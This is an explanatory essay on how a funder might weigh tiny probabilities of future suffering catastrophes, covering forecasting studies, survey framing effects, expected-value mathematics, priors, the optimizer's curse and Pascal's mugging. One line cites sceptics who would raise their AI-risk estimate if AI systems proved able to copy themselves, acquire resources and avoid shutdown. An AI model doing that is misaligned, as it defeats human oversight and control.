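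Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge how much their design favoured the forecasters. They picked slow-moving questions on which change was neither very rare nor very common. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in change. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 1% chance had to write zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The study can show that specialists were good at telling likelier events from less likely ones, but not whether anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

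The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists' estimates averaged 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, while the others' averaged 13% and 18%. No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better. But when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). For an event this rare, a single outcome determines which group appears more skilled. Over 100 years, the two groups' averages were almost identical (40% and 42%), so choosing the better forecasters would barely have changed the estimate.

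*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes supplementing accuracy scores with other measures, such as how well people predict each other's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the people best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. Knowing that they understood the debate is useful, but a person can predict opinions well without knowing whether those opinions are correct.

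### How the question changes the answer

The most troubling result is that the public's estimates fell sharply when researchers asked the question differently. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters. The researchers then showed the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians became 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

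The estimate for extinction had fallen by a factor of 750,000. That is a larger gap than the one between the example funder's advisers, whose estimates of the catastrophe probability differ by a factor of 100,000.

The researchers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. In a follow-up, they removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, their answers would reflect a judgement that the risk was very low, but the specific number would come from the questionnaire.

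When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, without data, expected a smaller effect on these groups because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. A reader, also without data, replied that even an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could transform an estimate.

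Other surveys of the public vary just as widely:

- Spencer Greenberg asked online workers about extinction within 50 years and found a median of 1 in 10 million. *The case for reducing existential risk* reports that he repeated the survey three times and got higher medians each time, the highest being 1 in 100.
- Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found a median of around 15% among Americans for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The single most common answer was about 1%.
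- Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The American median for extinction this century was 5%.

The last figure matches the institute's first result exactly. This is less reassuring than a successful repetition would normally be, because the institute's own respondents no longer answered 5% when they were asked differently.

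The "1 in X" format does not necessarily reveal what people really think. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. It recommends using expected frequencies for probabilities below 1% and giving the same figure in more than one format. A funder can use this advice to test an adviser's estimate. An adviser who says "0.1%" should be equally willing to say "1 in 1,000" and to explain why the catastrophe is about 300 times as likely as a given person being killed by lightning. If the adviser hesitates, they probably meant little more than "unlikely" by the original number.

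### Forecasts about digital minds

Few forecasts deal directly with future suffering. The closest is probably a survey of 67 people in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025). The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, meaning the capacity for a life to go well or badly. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

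The median participant thought digital minds were 90% likely to be possible in principle and 73% likely to exist at some point. The median estimates were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The 2040 median varied by specialty. It was 50.5% among digital-minds researchers, 50% among AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so their median could easily have been different, but it fits the pattern of the 2022 tournament, in which people with a forecasting record gave dramatic possibilities lower probabilities than people who studied them did.

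For the questions on welfare, Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers implied that within five years of that date, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Participants disagreed on whether this welfare would be positive, neutral or negative overall, although the answers leaned slightly towards positive. Optimists said that designers could build minds to flourish and that minds might be able to modify themselves. Pessimists worried that designers would neglect welfare, that people would mistreat digital minds, and that training might itself be painful. Most participants expected little of the total welfare to arise before a system's release, but some thought intense suffering during training could outweigh the other experiences.

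Even a unanimous answer would not have given a funder the probability of a suffering catastrophe, because a future with positive net welfare can still contain one. The survey is more useful for estimating two factors behind that probability: how many minds there might be and whether they could suffer. On these, the experts' typical answers differed by a factor of about three rather than by many orders of magnitude. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important, so this agreement may partly reflect who took part.

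### When the argument itself may be wrong

An adviser may offer a calculation instead of a hunch. Calculations can yield much smaller numbers than anyone would dare to guess, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why those numbers need correcting. A calculated probability tells the reader how likely the catastrophe is if the argument behind the calculation is sound. To find out how likely it is overall, the reader also has to allow for the argument being flawed:

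P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report calculates a probability of 10^-9, or one in a billion. The report looks solid, so the reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Then

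P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The catastrophe is about a thousand times more likely than the report states. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making its calculation more precise would barely change the total.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results. An argument can also be wrong even if its arithmetic is right. Ord and colleagues distinguish between the calculation, the model of the particular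 situation, and the underlying theory. If each has a 99% chance of being adequate given that the ones before it are, there is about a 97% chance that all three are adequate. For suffering risks, the theory might be an account of consciousness, and 99% confidence in such an account would be extraordinary.

The same formula applies to alarming arguments. The following figures are invented, apart from the first row.

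| Calculated probability | Chance the argument is flawed | Probability if it is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 0.1% | 10^-3 | 10^-6 |
| 10^-9 | 1% | 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-8 |
| 99.9% | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 10^-6 | 5% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 10^-6 | 10^-4 |

Doubt about an argument moves an extreme estimate towards what the reader would believe without the argument. A very small doubt can raise a near-zero estimate by orders of magnitude. High estimates fall more slowly, and even a 50% chance that the argument is wrong at most halves an estimate of 10%. To reduce that estimate by a factor of a thousand, the reader has to be almost certain that the argument fails. Such certainty may be reasonable, for instance when the argument depends on a long chain of speculative premises.

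Philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts the burden of proof mainly on people who dismiss risks. He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers there estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price asks whether people who dismiss a catastrophic risk have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. The formula gives his question some force, but it also shows that the answer depends heavily on the third column of the table. Someone who initially thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible will still think so after finding a flaw in one argument that it won't happen.

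A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If two arguments both support 10^-9 and each has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the example above, the overall probability then drops from 10^-6 to about 2 × 10^-9. But arguments about suffering risks often share premises, and two calculations that rely on the same theory of consciousness would both fail if that theory were wrong.

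When the calculated probability of a catastrophe is close to zero, an error nearly always means that the true probability is higher, because it cannot be below zero. The funder also has to estimate how much a programme would change that probability, and this estimate can be wrong in either direction because well-meant work can backfire. If an adviser calculates that $10 million would lower the risk by 10^-14 and the argument turns out to be flawed, the money might do far more good than expected, or it might do harm.

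### What to ask about a stated number

Suppose an adviser tells the funder that the probability of a suffering catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Five questions would help the funder judge how far to trust that estimate.

1. **What event does it describe?** The adviser should say how much suffering counts, and whether a mostly happy future could qualify.
2. **Over what period, and on what conditions?** A constant risk of 1% a year becomes 63% over a century, and Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters usually raised their estimates too little as the period grew. The adviser should also say whether the number assumes that humanity survives, or that nobody does any more to prevent the disaster.
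3. **Where did it come from?** It might be a calculation, a survey median or a personal guess. If it is a calculation, the funder needs the chance that the argument is flawed, and if it came from a survey, the exact question and who answered. Evidence for one step in a story is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to give a probability of extinction at all and ask for separate support for every link between an initial failure and the final outcome.
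4. **How wide is the range?** The spread between advisers and one adviser's own uncertainty are different things, and a narrow range around a group's median reveals neither. Some advisers may reasonably offer only a range.
5. **What would change it?** In the institute's debate over AI, the sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent evaluators concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. An adviser who can name nothing comparable has given the funder a number that no research could improve.

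## Turning an estimate into an expected value

An adviser who answers all five questions well may still give the funder a range instead of a number. In the six-factor calculation, for example, the adviser estimates that a catastrophe would involve about 10^15 years of severe suffering, with a 90% range from 10^11 to 10^19. To compare this with pain relief, the funder has to turn the whole range into one expected value. The expected value of such a wide range can be millions of times higher than the middle figure, so the funder can't use the middle figure instead.

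### The gap between the mean and the median

Suppose the adviser thought that 10^14, 10^15 and 10^16 years were equally likely. The median, or middle value, would be 10^15. The mean, which is the expected value, would be 3.7 × 10^15, because multiplying by ten adds far more years than dividing by ten removes.

The six-factor estimate has a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is *s* orders of magnitude, then

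mean ÷ median = 10^(1.15 × s²)

where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. For the six-factor estimate, *s* is 2.45 and s² is 6, so the mean is about eight million times the median. The expected amount of suffering is then 8 × 10^21 years, which is above the top of the adviser's own 90% range. Only about one outcome in 400 is that bad. Half of the expected suffering comes from outcomes above 6 × 10^28 years, and their combined probability is less than one in 100 million.

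Because the formula squares *s*, the mean is very sensitive to the assumed width. If each factor had a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude instead of one, the mean would be only 53 times the median. If the standard deviation stayed at one order but every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the mean would be about 10^24 times the median. The adviser's middle estimate is 10^15 in all three cases, so a funder who asks only for a best guess will not learn what width the adviser assumed, which is the assumption that matters most.

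The expected value also depends on how much suffering the adviser thinks a catastrophe could involve. If the adviser sets the maximum at 10^21 years and lowers every larger figure to that limit, only 0.7% of the outcomes change, but the expected value falls by a factor of about 600.

The same problem applies to the difference the example funder's targeted programme would make. The advisers' estimates of it range from 10^-18 to 10^-8, with a midpoint of 10^-13. The funder could treat that range in several ways.

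| Treatment of the range | Mean difference made | Expected years spared |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the midpoint | 10^-13 | 10^7 |
| Make every order of magnitude in the range equally likely, and allow nothing outside it | 4 × 10^-10 | 4 × 10^10 |
| Use a log-normal distribution with 90% of its probability in the range | 4 × 10^-3 | 4 × 10^17 |

All three treatments have the same median. In the last row, which uses the log-normal, $10 million lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points on average, about 400,000 times the most optimistic adviser's estimate. Nearly all of that average comes from the upper tail, where the programme would lower the probability by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The funder should therefore reject the log-normal here. But the first two rows still differ by a factor of 4,000, and nothing the advisers have said shows which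 is right.

Uncertainty can also reverse a decision. If the median difference made were 10^-15, a funder who used only the median would choose pain relief, which would look ten times better than the targeted programme. With a log-normal spread of 0.93 orders of magnitude around that median, the two programmes would have equal expected value. With any wider spread, the targeted programme would have the higher expected value, so knowing less about the difference it makes would make it look better.

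### How much suffering lies in the worst futures

If most expected suffering lies in a few very bad futures, a funder has a reason to study those futures and give the rest less attention. To test whether it does, Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* proposes ranking all possible futures by the suffering they contain and calculating what share of the expected total falls in the worst 1%. A share above 50% is one possible threshold for saying that the worst cases dominate.

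Baumann also uses the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and approaches 1 as suffering becomes concentrated in a tiny fraction of futures. The coefficient for global income is between 0.61 and 0.68, and Baumann suggests that 0.75 or more might count as dominance by extremes.

For a log-normal distribution, both measures depend only on the standard deviation. Baumann gives it in natural logarithms, where one order of magnitude is about 2.3 units.

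| Standard deviation (natural logarithm) | Orders of magnitude | Mean ÷ median | Share in the worst 1% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 9% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 7.4 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 2.8 | 1.22 | 53 | 69% | 0.95 |
| 5.6 | 2.45 | 8 million | 99.95% | Above 0.999 |

The last two rows show the narrower and wider versions of the six-factor estimate. The share in the worst 1% rises above half once the standard deviation reaches about one order of magnitude, which is modest uncertainty for this subject.

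Baumann nevertheless reaches a moderate conclusion, partly because he prefers to compare the states that civilization might settle into, such as one in which powerful groups cooperate and one in which they fight. For each state, he would average the amount of suffering over the big unanswered questions, and he doubts that the resulting averages span more than about six orders of magnitude. He doesn't think the funder should look at the total suffering that eventually occurs, since that may vary enormously just because nobody knows how large the universe is, which doesn't show which futures deserve attention.

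Baumann also looks at how people treat other dangers. War deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, so it is at least plausible to concentrate on preventing the worst wars. Police forces spend a large share of their budgets, but not all, on the worst crimes. Even today's suffering may be less concentrated than it seems, since industrial fishing and insect farming might cause as much of it as factory farming. He concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He adds that it may be impossible to do much about the worst futures, in which case their share of expected suffering would not matter to a funder.

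The analogies are reasonable, but six orders of magnitude is a wide range. Baumann ends by suggesting a log-normal model and asking how large its standard deviation is. On that model, if the range covers nearly all the possibilities (three standard deviations on each side), the standard deviation is one order of magnitude and the worst 1% of possibilities contain 49% of expected suffering. If the range covers only 90% of the possibilities, the worst 1% contain 97%. His moderate conclusion would require a smaller spread than the one he is willing to consider.

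Magnus Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* that even if the worst 1% of futures do dominate, they may have little in common. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, are more than three million people who made their money in many different industries. Word frequencies are even more unequal. In one collection of American English texts, "the" makes up about 7% of the words, and just 135 words make up half. Those 135 are only 0.27% of the vocabulary, but a funder dealing with 135 separate sources of suffering would still have a broad task.

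If the sources of future suffering followed the same pattern as the words, a broad programme could do more good than a targeted one. A targeted programme that removed one part in 1,000 of the largest source would prevent 0.007% of expected suffering. A broad programme that removed only one part in 5,000 from each of the top 135 sources would prevent 0.01%. Vinding claims only that a heavy tail does not rule out such effects. He adds that people may misidentify the largest source, and that a targeted programme loses more from this mistake. Baumann credits him with the similar point that someone can accept that extremes dominate without betting on any particular extreme scenario.

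### When the expected value does not exist

Every distribution so far has had a mean, even if it was hard to estimate. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the value of humanity's future may have no mean, even if that value is certain to be finite.

His argument relies on distributions such as the Cauchy distribution, which gives a value *v* the probability density

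p(v) = 1 ÷ (π × (1 + v²))

On a graph, this looks like an ordinary bell curve centred on zero, but with much thicker tails. To find the expected value, one multiplies each possible value by its density and adds up the results. Values between 10 and 100 contribute about 0.73 to the total, and so does every later order of magnitude, because the probabilities shrink as fast as the values grow. The positive side therefore adds up to infinity and the negative side to minus infinity. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so the expected value is undefined.

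To show why the future might be like this, Wilkinson imagines a time so distant that we have no specific evidence about what happens afterwards. By then, humanity may have spread into clusters so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. He assumes that each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The total number of years lived in all the clusters then has an extremely thick tail. Since life in the clusters could be good or bad on average, the total value has thick tails on both sides. He approximates it with a distribution whose tails are even thicker than the Cauchy distribution's, so each hundredfold increase in *v* adds ten times as much to the sum as the one before.

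Even if a funder doubts this model, giving it any probability above zero makes the overall expected value undefined, because adding an undefined quantity to ordinary ones leaves the total undefined. The funder then can't use expected value theory to compare any two actions. In Wilkinson's example, the theory wouldn't even imply that two breakfast cereals are equally good when the choice between them makes no difference to the future.

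A known physical limit on growth would make the expected value finite, but Wilkinson argues that we cannot be certain there is one. The possibility of a disaster striking every cluster at once doesn't rule out endless growth either, since such disasters may be physically impossible. His argument therefore depends on giving endless growth a probability above zero. Someone who accepts a limit still faces a milder version of the problem, because the size of the expected value depends on where the limit is. Without a limit, for someone who counts only suffering, the good outcomes drop out of the sum and the expected amount of suffering is infinite.

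Wilkinson's repair, which he calls Invariant Value Theory, compares options directly instead of giving each one a value first. It works in four steps:

1. Line up the two options' outcomes by percentile, so that the median of one meets the median of the other, and so on.
2. Find the difference in value at each percentile.
3. Leave out a small fraction at the top and bottom, and average the differences over the rest.
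4. See what the average approaches as the omitted fraction shrinks to zero.

For the two cereals, the difference is zero at every percentile, so the theory ranks them equally. If one action saves a life and otherwise leaves the future's prospects unchanged, that action is better at every percentile by the value of the life. The theory therefore ranks the options sensibly in both cases, where the ordinary calculation fails.

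It also has the much stranger result that, if the future is more likely to be good than bad, or the reverse, the slightest change in humanity's chance of survival is infinitely better or infinitely worse than any benefit to people alive now. The same is true of the slightest change in the odds that future lives will go well. If the scale of the catastrophe had no limit, the example funder's threshold of 10^-14 would disappear, and any reduction in the catastrophe's probability, however small, would beat any amount of pain relief. Wilkinson thinks every risk-neutral theory must have this result for such prospects. He shows that giving extreme outcomes less than proportional weight would also restore comparisons, but that would replace expected value instead of extending it.

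### Adjusting an estimate with a prior

Charity evaluators had a practical reason to distrust large expected values long before these results. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky objects to treating a rough guess like a careful measurement. Someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit might guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they took the estimates literally, they would let the child drown and keep the $1,000 for research.

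Karnofsky's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, the value one would expect before seeing the estimate. A website that ranks beers similarly added ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. A beer's score can move further from the average as it gets more real reviews.

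If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, the adjusted value is an average of the two, with each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

adjusted value = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises or threatens something astronomically large and asks for a little money. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim has an estimated value of *X* with an error that is also *X*, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 has an adjusted value of about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. The adjusted value falls as the stranger promises more because the error grows with the claim.

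For amounts that differ by many orders of magnitude, it makes more sense to apply the formula to exponents. Suppose the funder's experience suggests that $10 million usually prevents about 10^6 years of severe suffering, give or take one order of magnitude. An adviser estimates that the targeted programme would prevent 10^12 years, with an error of four orders. The variances are 1 and 16, so

adjusted exponent = (6 ÷ 1 + 12 ÷ 16) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 16) = 6.75 ÷ 1.0625 ≈ 6.35

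The adviser's estimate falls by a factor of about 450,000, to 10^6.35 (about 2.2 million) years. A funder who just assumed the estimate was 99.99% likely to be worthless would have divided it by only 10,000. Karnofsky warns against such improvised discounts, which can look cautious but still be far too small.

But 10^6.35 is a median, so a funder who reports it after the adjustment is no longer using expected value. The adjusted distribution still has a standard deviation of 0.97 orders of magnitude, so its mean is about 10^7.4, or 27 million years. That is 27 times the benefit of the pain-relief programme. Most of this advantage comes from the prior rather than the adviser, because the prior alone had a mean of 14 million years.

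### Why the shape of the prior matters

The result in this example depends mostly on the bell-shaped prior. Under that prior, the chance that $10 million could prevent 10^12 years is about one in a billion before the adviser says anything, because the exponent 12 is six standard deviations above the mean of 6. Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's article, agreed that estimates need adjusting but denied that a normal or log-normal prior is correct for cases like Pascal's mugging.

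A heavy-tailed prior gives extreme values a non-negligible probability. The table below shows the same calculation with a Cauchy prior for the exponent, again centred on 6 and with half its probability between 5 and 7. This prior gives values of 10^12 or more a 5% probability. The table also includes a better estimate, with an error of only one order of magnitude.

| Prior | Error in the estimate | Median exponent after adjustment | Chance that the true value exceeds 10^12 |
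|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4 orders | 6.35 | 3 in a billion |
| Cauchy | 4 orders | 6.75 | 6.5% |
| Bell curve | 1 order | 9 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Cauchy | 1 order | 11.6 | 37% |

With the more reliable estimate, the bell-shaped prior pulls the median exponent halfway back to 6, while the Cauchy prior hardly moves it. Under the bell-shaped prior, an estimate of 10^12 is much easier to explain as an error than as a true value. The Cauchy prior allows for rare programmes that achieve this much, so error is not the better explanation.

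With the less reliable estimate, the two medians are close, but the expected values differ greatly. A 6.5% chance of preventing at least 10^12 years contributes at least 6.5 × 10^10 years to the expected value, more than two thousand times the mean under the bell-shaped prior. To choose a prior, the funder therefore has to judge whether a few programmes are vastly better than the rest, which is what they wanted to learn from the calculation.

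Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), written by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that funders usually lack a usable prior. Companies can estimate one from long records of predicted and actual results, but charities working on new problems have no such records, and the author thinks it is a mistake to treat ignorance as a probability distribution. When he tried to state the probability that someone would emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime, he first thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Karnofsky also concedes that people can rarely justify a formal prior, and he would rather state an intuition openly than hide it in a formula.

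Coverage Critic suggests looking at an opportunity through several different models and trusting it more if it looks good in most of them. If the funder instead averages the models and maximizes expected value, a single extreme model will still dominate, as one reader pointed out in a discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*. Suppose the funder is 99% confident in the bell-shaped prior and gives a 1% chance to a model on which the programme prevents 10^12 years. The average is then about 10^10 years. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* uses this to argue against low estimates, because they require almost no confidence in any high-stakes model. The arithmetic is correct, but it would hold for any model with a large enough number in it, including one invented to produce a high estimate.

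### The optimizer's curse

An adjustment is especially important when the funder has compared many options, because the option that looks best has probably been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that this happens even if the individual estimates are unbiased. If three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a funder who always picks that option will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

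The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, since errors are then less likely to change the ranking. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In their original simulation, the average disappointment was 0.22 for options one unit apart. Their correction (2007) raised this to 0.54 after a reader found an error.

A funder who compares three equally good programmes, with an error of one order of magnitude in each estimate, will overrate the apparent winner by a factor of about seven at the median. With 30 programmes, the factor is about 110. Someone who lists dozens of ways a suffering catastrophe could happen and then picks the most alarming is exposed to the same winner's curse. The curse is weaker if all the estimates share the same error, for instance because they depend on the same theory of consciousness, since a shared error shifts them all together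 without changing their ranking.

Statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that picking the option with the highest estimate need not be a bad decision, but believing the estimate is a mistake. He is right when all the estimates are equally reliable, because shrinking them all by the same proportion does not change their order. When some are much less reliable than others, the option with the highest estimate can be the wrong choice.

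*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, demonstrates this with a simulation of 30 charities. Their true effects, in lives saved per million dollars, have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The estimates have errors of 50 for the 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. Over 10,000 runs, the charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

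Smith and Winkler's correction is Karnofsky's adjustment in another form. If the prior is zero, one multiplies each estimate by

1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²)

This gives 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded one's to rank equally. With the correction, titotal's simulation picked a grounded charity 90% of the time and chose correctly 75% of the time.

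The simulation assumes that the true effects of speculative charities vary no more than those of grounded ones, and titotal says that other assumptions would give different results. If the true effects of the speculative charities had a spread of 400, their multiplier would also be 0.8 and they would need no extra discount. This matters for suffering risks because people who work on them believe that the true effects vary enormously. *Given the optimizer’s cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?*, a reply to titotal, accepts at most the narrower claim that single estimates of unresearched and narrowly defined risks are likely to be too high. It also objects that the model leaves out how people revise their estimates as evidence comes in.

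GiveWell discounts particular weak points in its estimates rather than applying a general correction for the optimizer's curse. For example, it multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because most of the evidence for their effect on income comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. No comparable experiment exists for a suffering catastrophe, so a funder would have to invent the multiplier.

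Errors in estimating tiny probabilities can also inflate expected values. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal's friend Arnauld points out that a person may be equally likely to overestimate a probability tenfold and to underestimate it tenfold. These errors raise expected values on average, because the overestimates add more than the underestimates remove. Arnauld recommends planning for this before hearing any offer. Awkwardly, the plan also means that Pascal should be more generous to a mugger who looks exceptionally dishonest than his own estimate suggests, because a surprisingly low estimate is probably too low, just as a surprisingly high one is probably too high. Russell concludes that allowing for error changes how large a promise has to be before Pascal should accept it, but that some promises will always be large enough.

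### Penalties for unusual influence

Another correction applies to claims that one person or one grant could affect an astronomical number of beings. The economist Robin Hanson proposed what others later called a leverage penalty. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of 10^20 others, because most people have to be among those affected. Someone who seems to be in that position should therefore start with a probability of roughly 1 in 10^20 that they are. Because this probability falls as fast as the stakes rise, the two cancel when multiplied to get the expected value.

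Applied loosely to the example funder, the penalty would set the probability of making a difference at 10^-20 before any evidence, giving an expected benefit of one year of suffering prevented. To match the expected benefit of pain relief, the funder would need enough evidence to raise that probability a millionfold, to 10^-14. Twenty independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each doubled the odds. Baumann notes that the penalty applies only to the prior, so a strong body of evidence can overcome it. Otherwise, people would have to keep denying their influence however much evidence they saw, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky found hard to accept. The funder would still have to judge whether 20 speculative arguments about the far future are independent, and whether any of them doubles the odds.

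Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has a related argument based on simulations. A civilization large enough to make the far future important would also have the computing power to simulate many people like us. If it did, most people who believe they live at the start of a vast future would be wrong, and their simulated worlds might end long before that future arrived. Suppose one real funder and a million simulated ones reason alike and make the same choice. Relieving pain now would produce its benefit about a million times, provided the simulated patients can feel pain, while working on the far future would produce its benefit only once. This reduces the advantage of long-term work by a factor of about a million, and a richer future could reduce it further by running more simulations.

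The size of this correction is as speculative as the estimate it corrects. It depends on whether simulated people can suffer, how many there would be, how long their worlds would last and whether people should count their copies' choices as their own. Long-term work could still come out ahead after the correction. In the most favourable row of the funder's first table, the targeted programme was a million times better than pain relief, so it would take about a million copies to make the two roughly equal.

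### Possibilities that cancel out

The corrections above reduce the value of a remote possibility. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) instead look for other remote possibilities that could offset it. In their example, a mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for his wallet. A stranger then asks how likely it is that somebody else in the alley will give Pascal the same reward for keeping the wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's promise coming true. He had not considered it because the mugger had drawn his attention only to the possible reward for giving up the wallet.

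This reply does not justify ignoring every small probability. In Hiller and Hasan's example, driving a car adds slightly to climate change. It could by some fluke make the world better, but harm is more likely, so the possibilities are not symmetrical and the small risk still counts. Hiller and Hasan say their argument answers appeals to the far future only where the possibilities are symmetrical, which they believe is true in at least some cases.

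Funding the targeted programme could also make the catastrophe more likely, perhaps by spreading a dangerous idea. Suppose the programme has a probability of 10^-10 of preventing the disaster and 9.9 × 10^-11 of causing it. These nearly cancel, but the remaining 10^-12 is a hundred times the funder's threshold. Pain relief becomes the better choice only if the two probabilities cancel to within about one part in 10,000. Someone who knows of a specific mechanism by which the programme helps will usually deny that the balance is so exact, but anyone who thinks the mechanism could just as easily work in reverse cannot put a number on either probability.

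Baumann's advice on wagers applies when a funder acts on a possibility mainly because it would matter so much if true. A funder might bet that the world is large, that it will contain a lot of suffering, or that people today can do something about it. These bets can conflict, because betting on a bad future partly means betting that powerful groups will refuse to compromise, while betting that people can influence the future partly means betting that those groups will compromise. Baumann recommends changing priorities only moderately and keeping wagers strictly separate from beliefs. A funder who acts as if a catastrophe were likely, because the money would matter only in that case, should not tell people that it is likely.

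## Whether the argument is fanatical

A funder who distinguishes wagers from beliefs may still let a tiny probability determine where the money goes. Critics compare this to paying the stranger in Pascal's mugging.

In the original version of the argument, *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again. According to *Pascal's Mugging*, a threat can become much bigger without becoming much more complicated, because such numbers take very few symbols to write. If simpler claims get higher probabilities, the stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

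Bostrom's mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. He offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days for a wallet that is worth one happy day to him, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days, so by that calculation Pascal should hand over the wallet. Pascal's religious wager, which gave the mugging its name, offers an infinite reward in heaven. The mugging needs only finite amounts, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, so it can't be dismissed as another paradox about infinity.

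Both muggings rely on fanaticism. Applied to suffering, fanaticism is the principle that reducing the probability of a catastrophe, however slightly, is better than relieving any given amount of suffering for certain, if the catastrophe is bad enough. A critic who accuses a funder of fanaticism has to show both that this principle is wrong and that the case for working on suffering risks depends on it.

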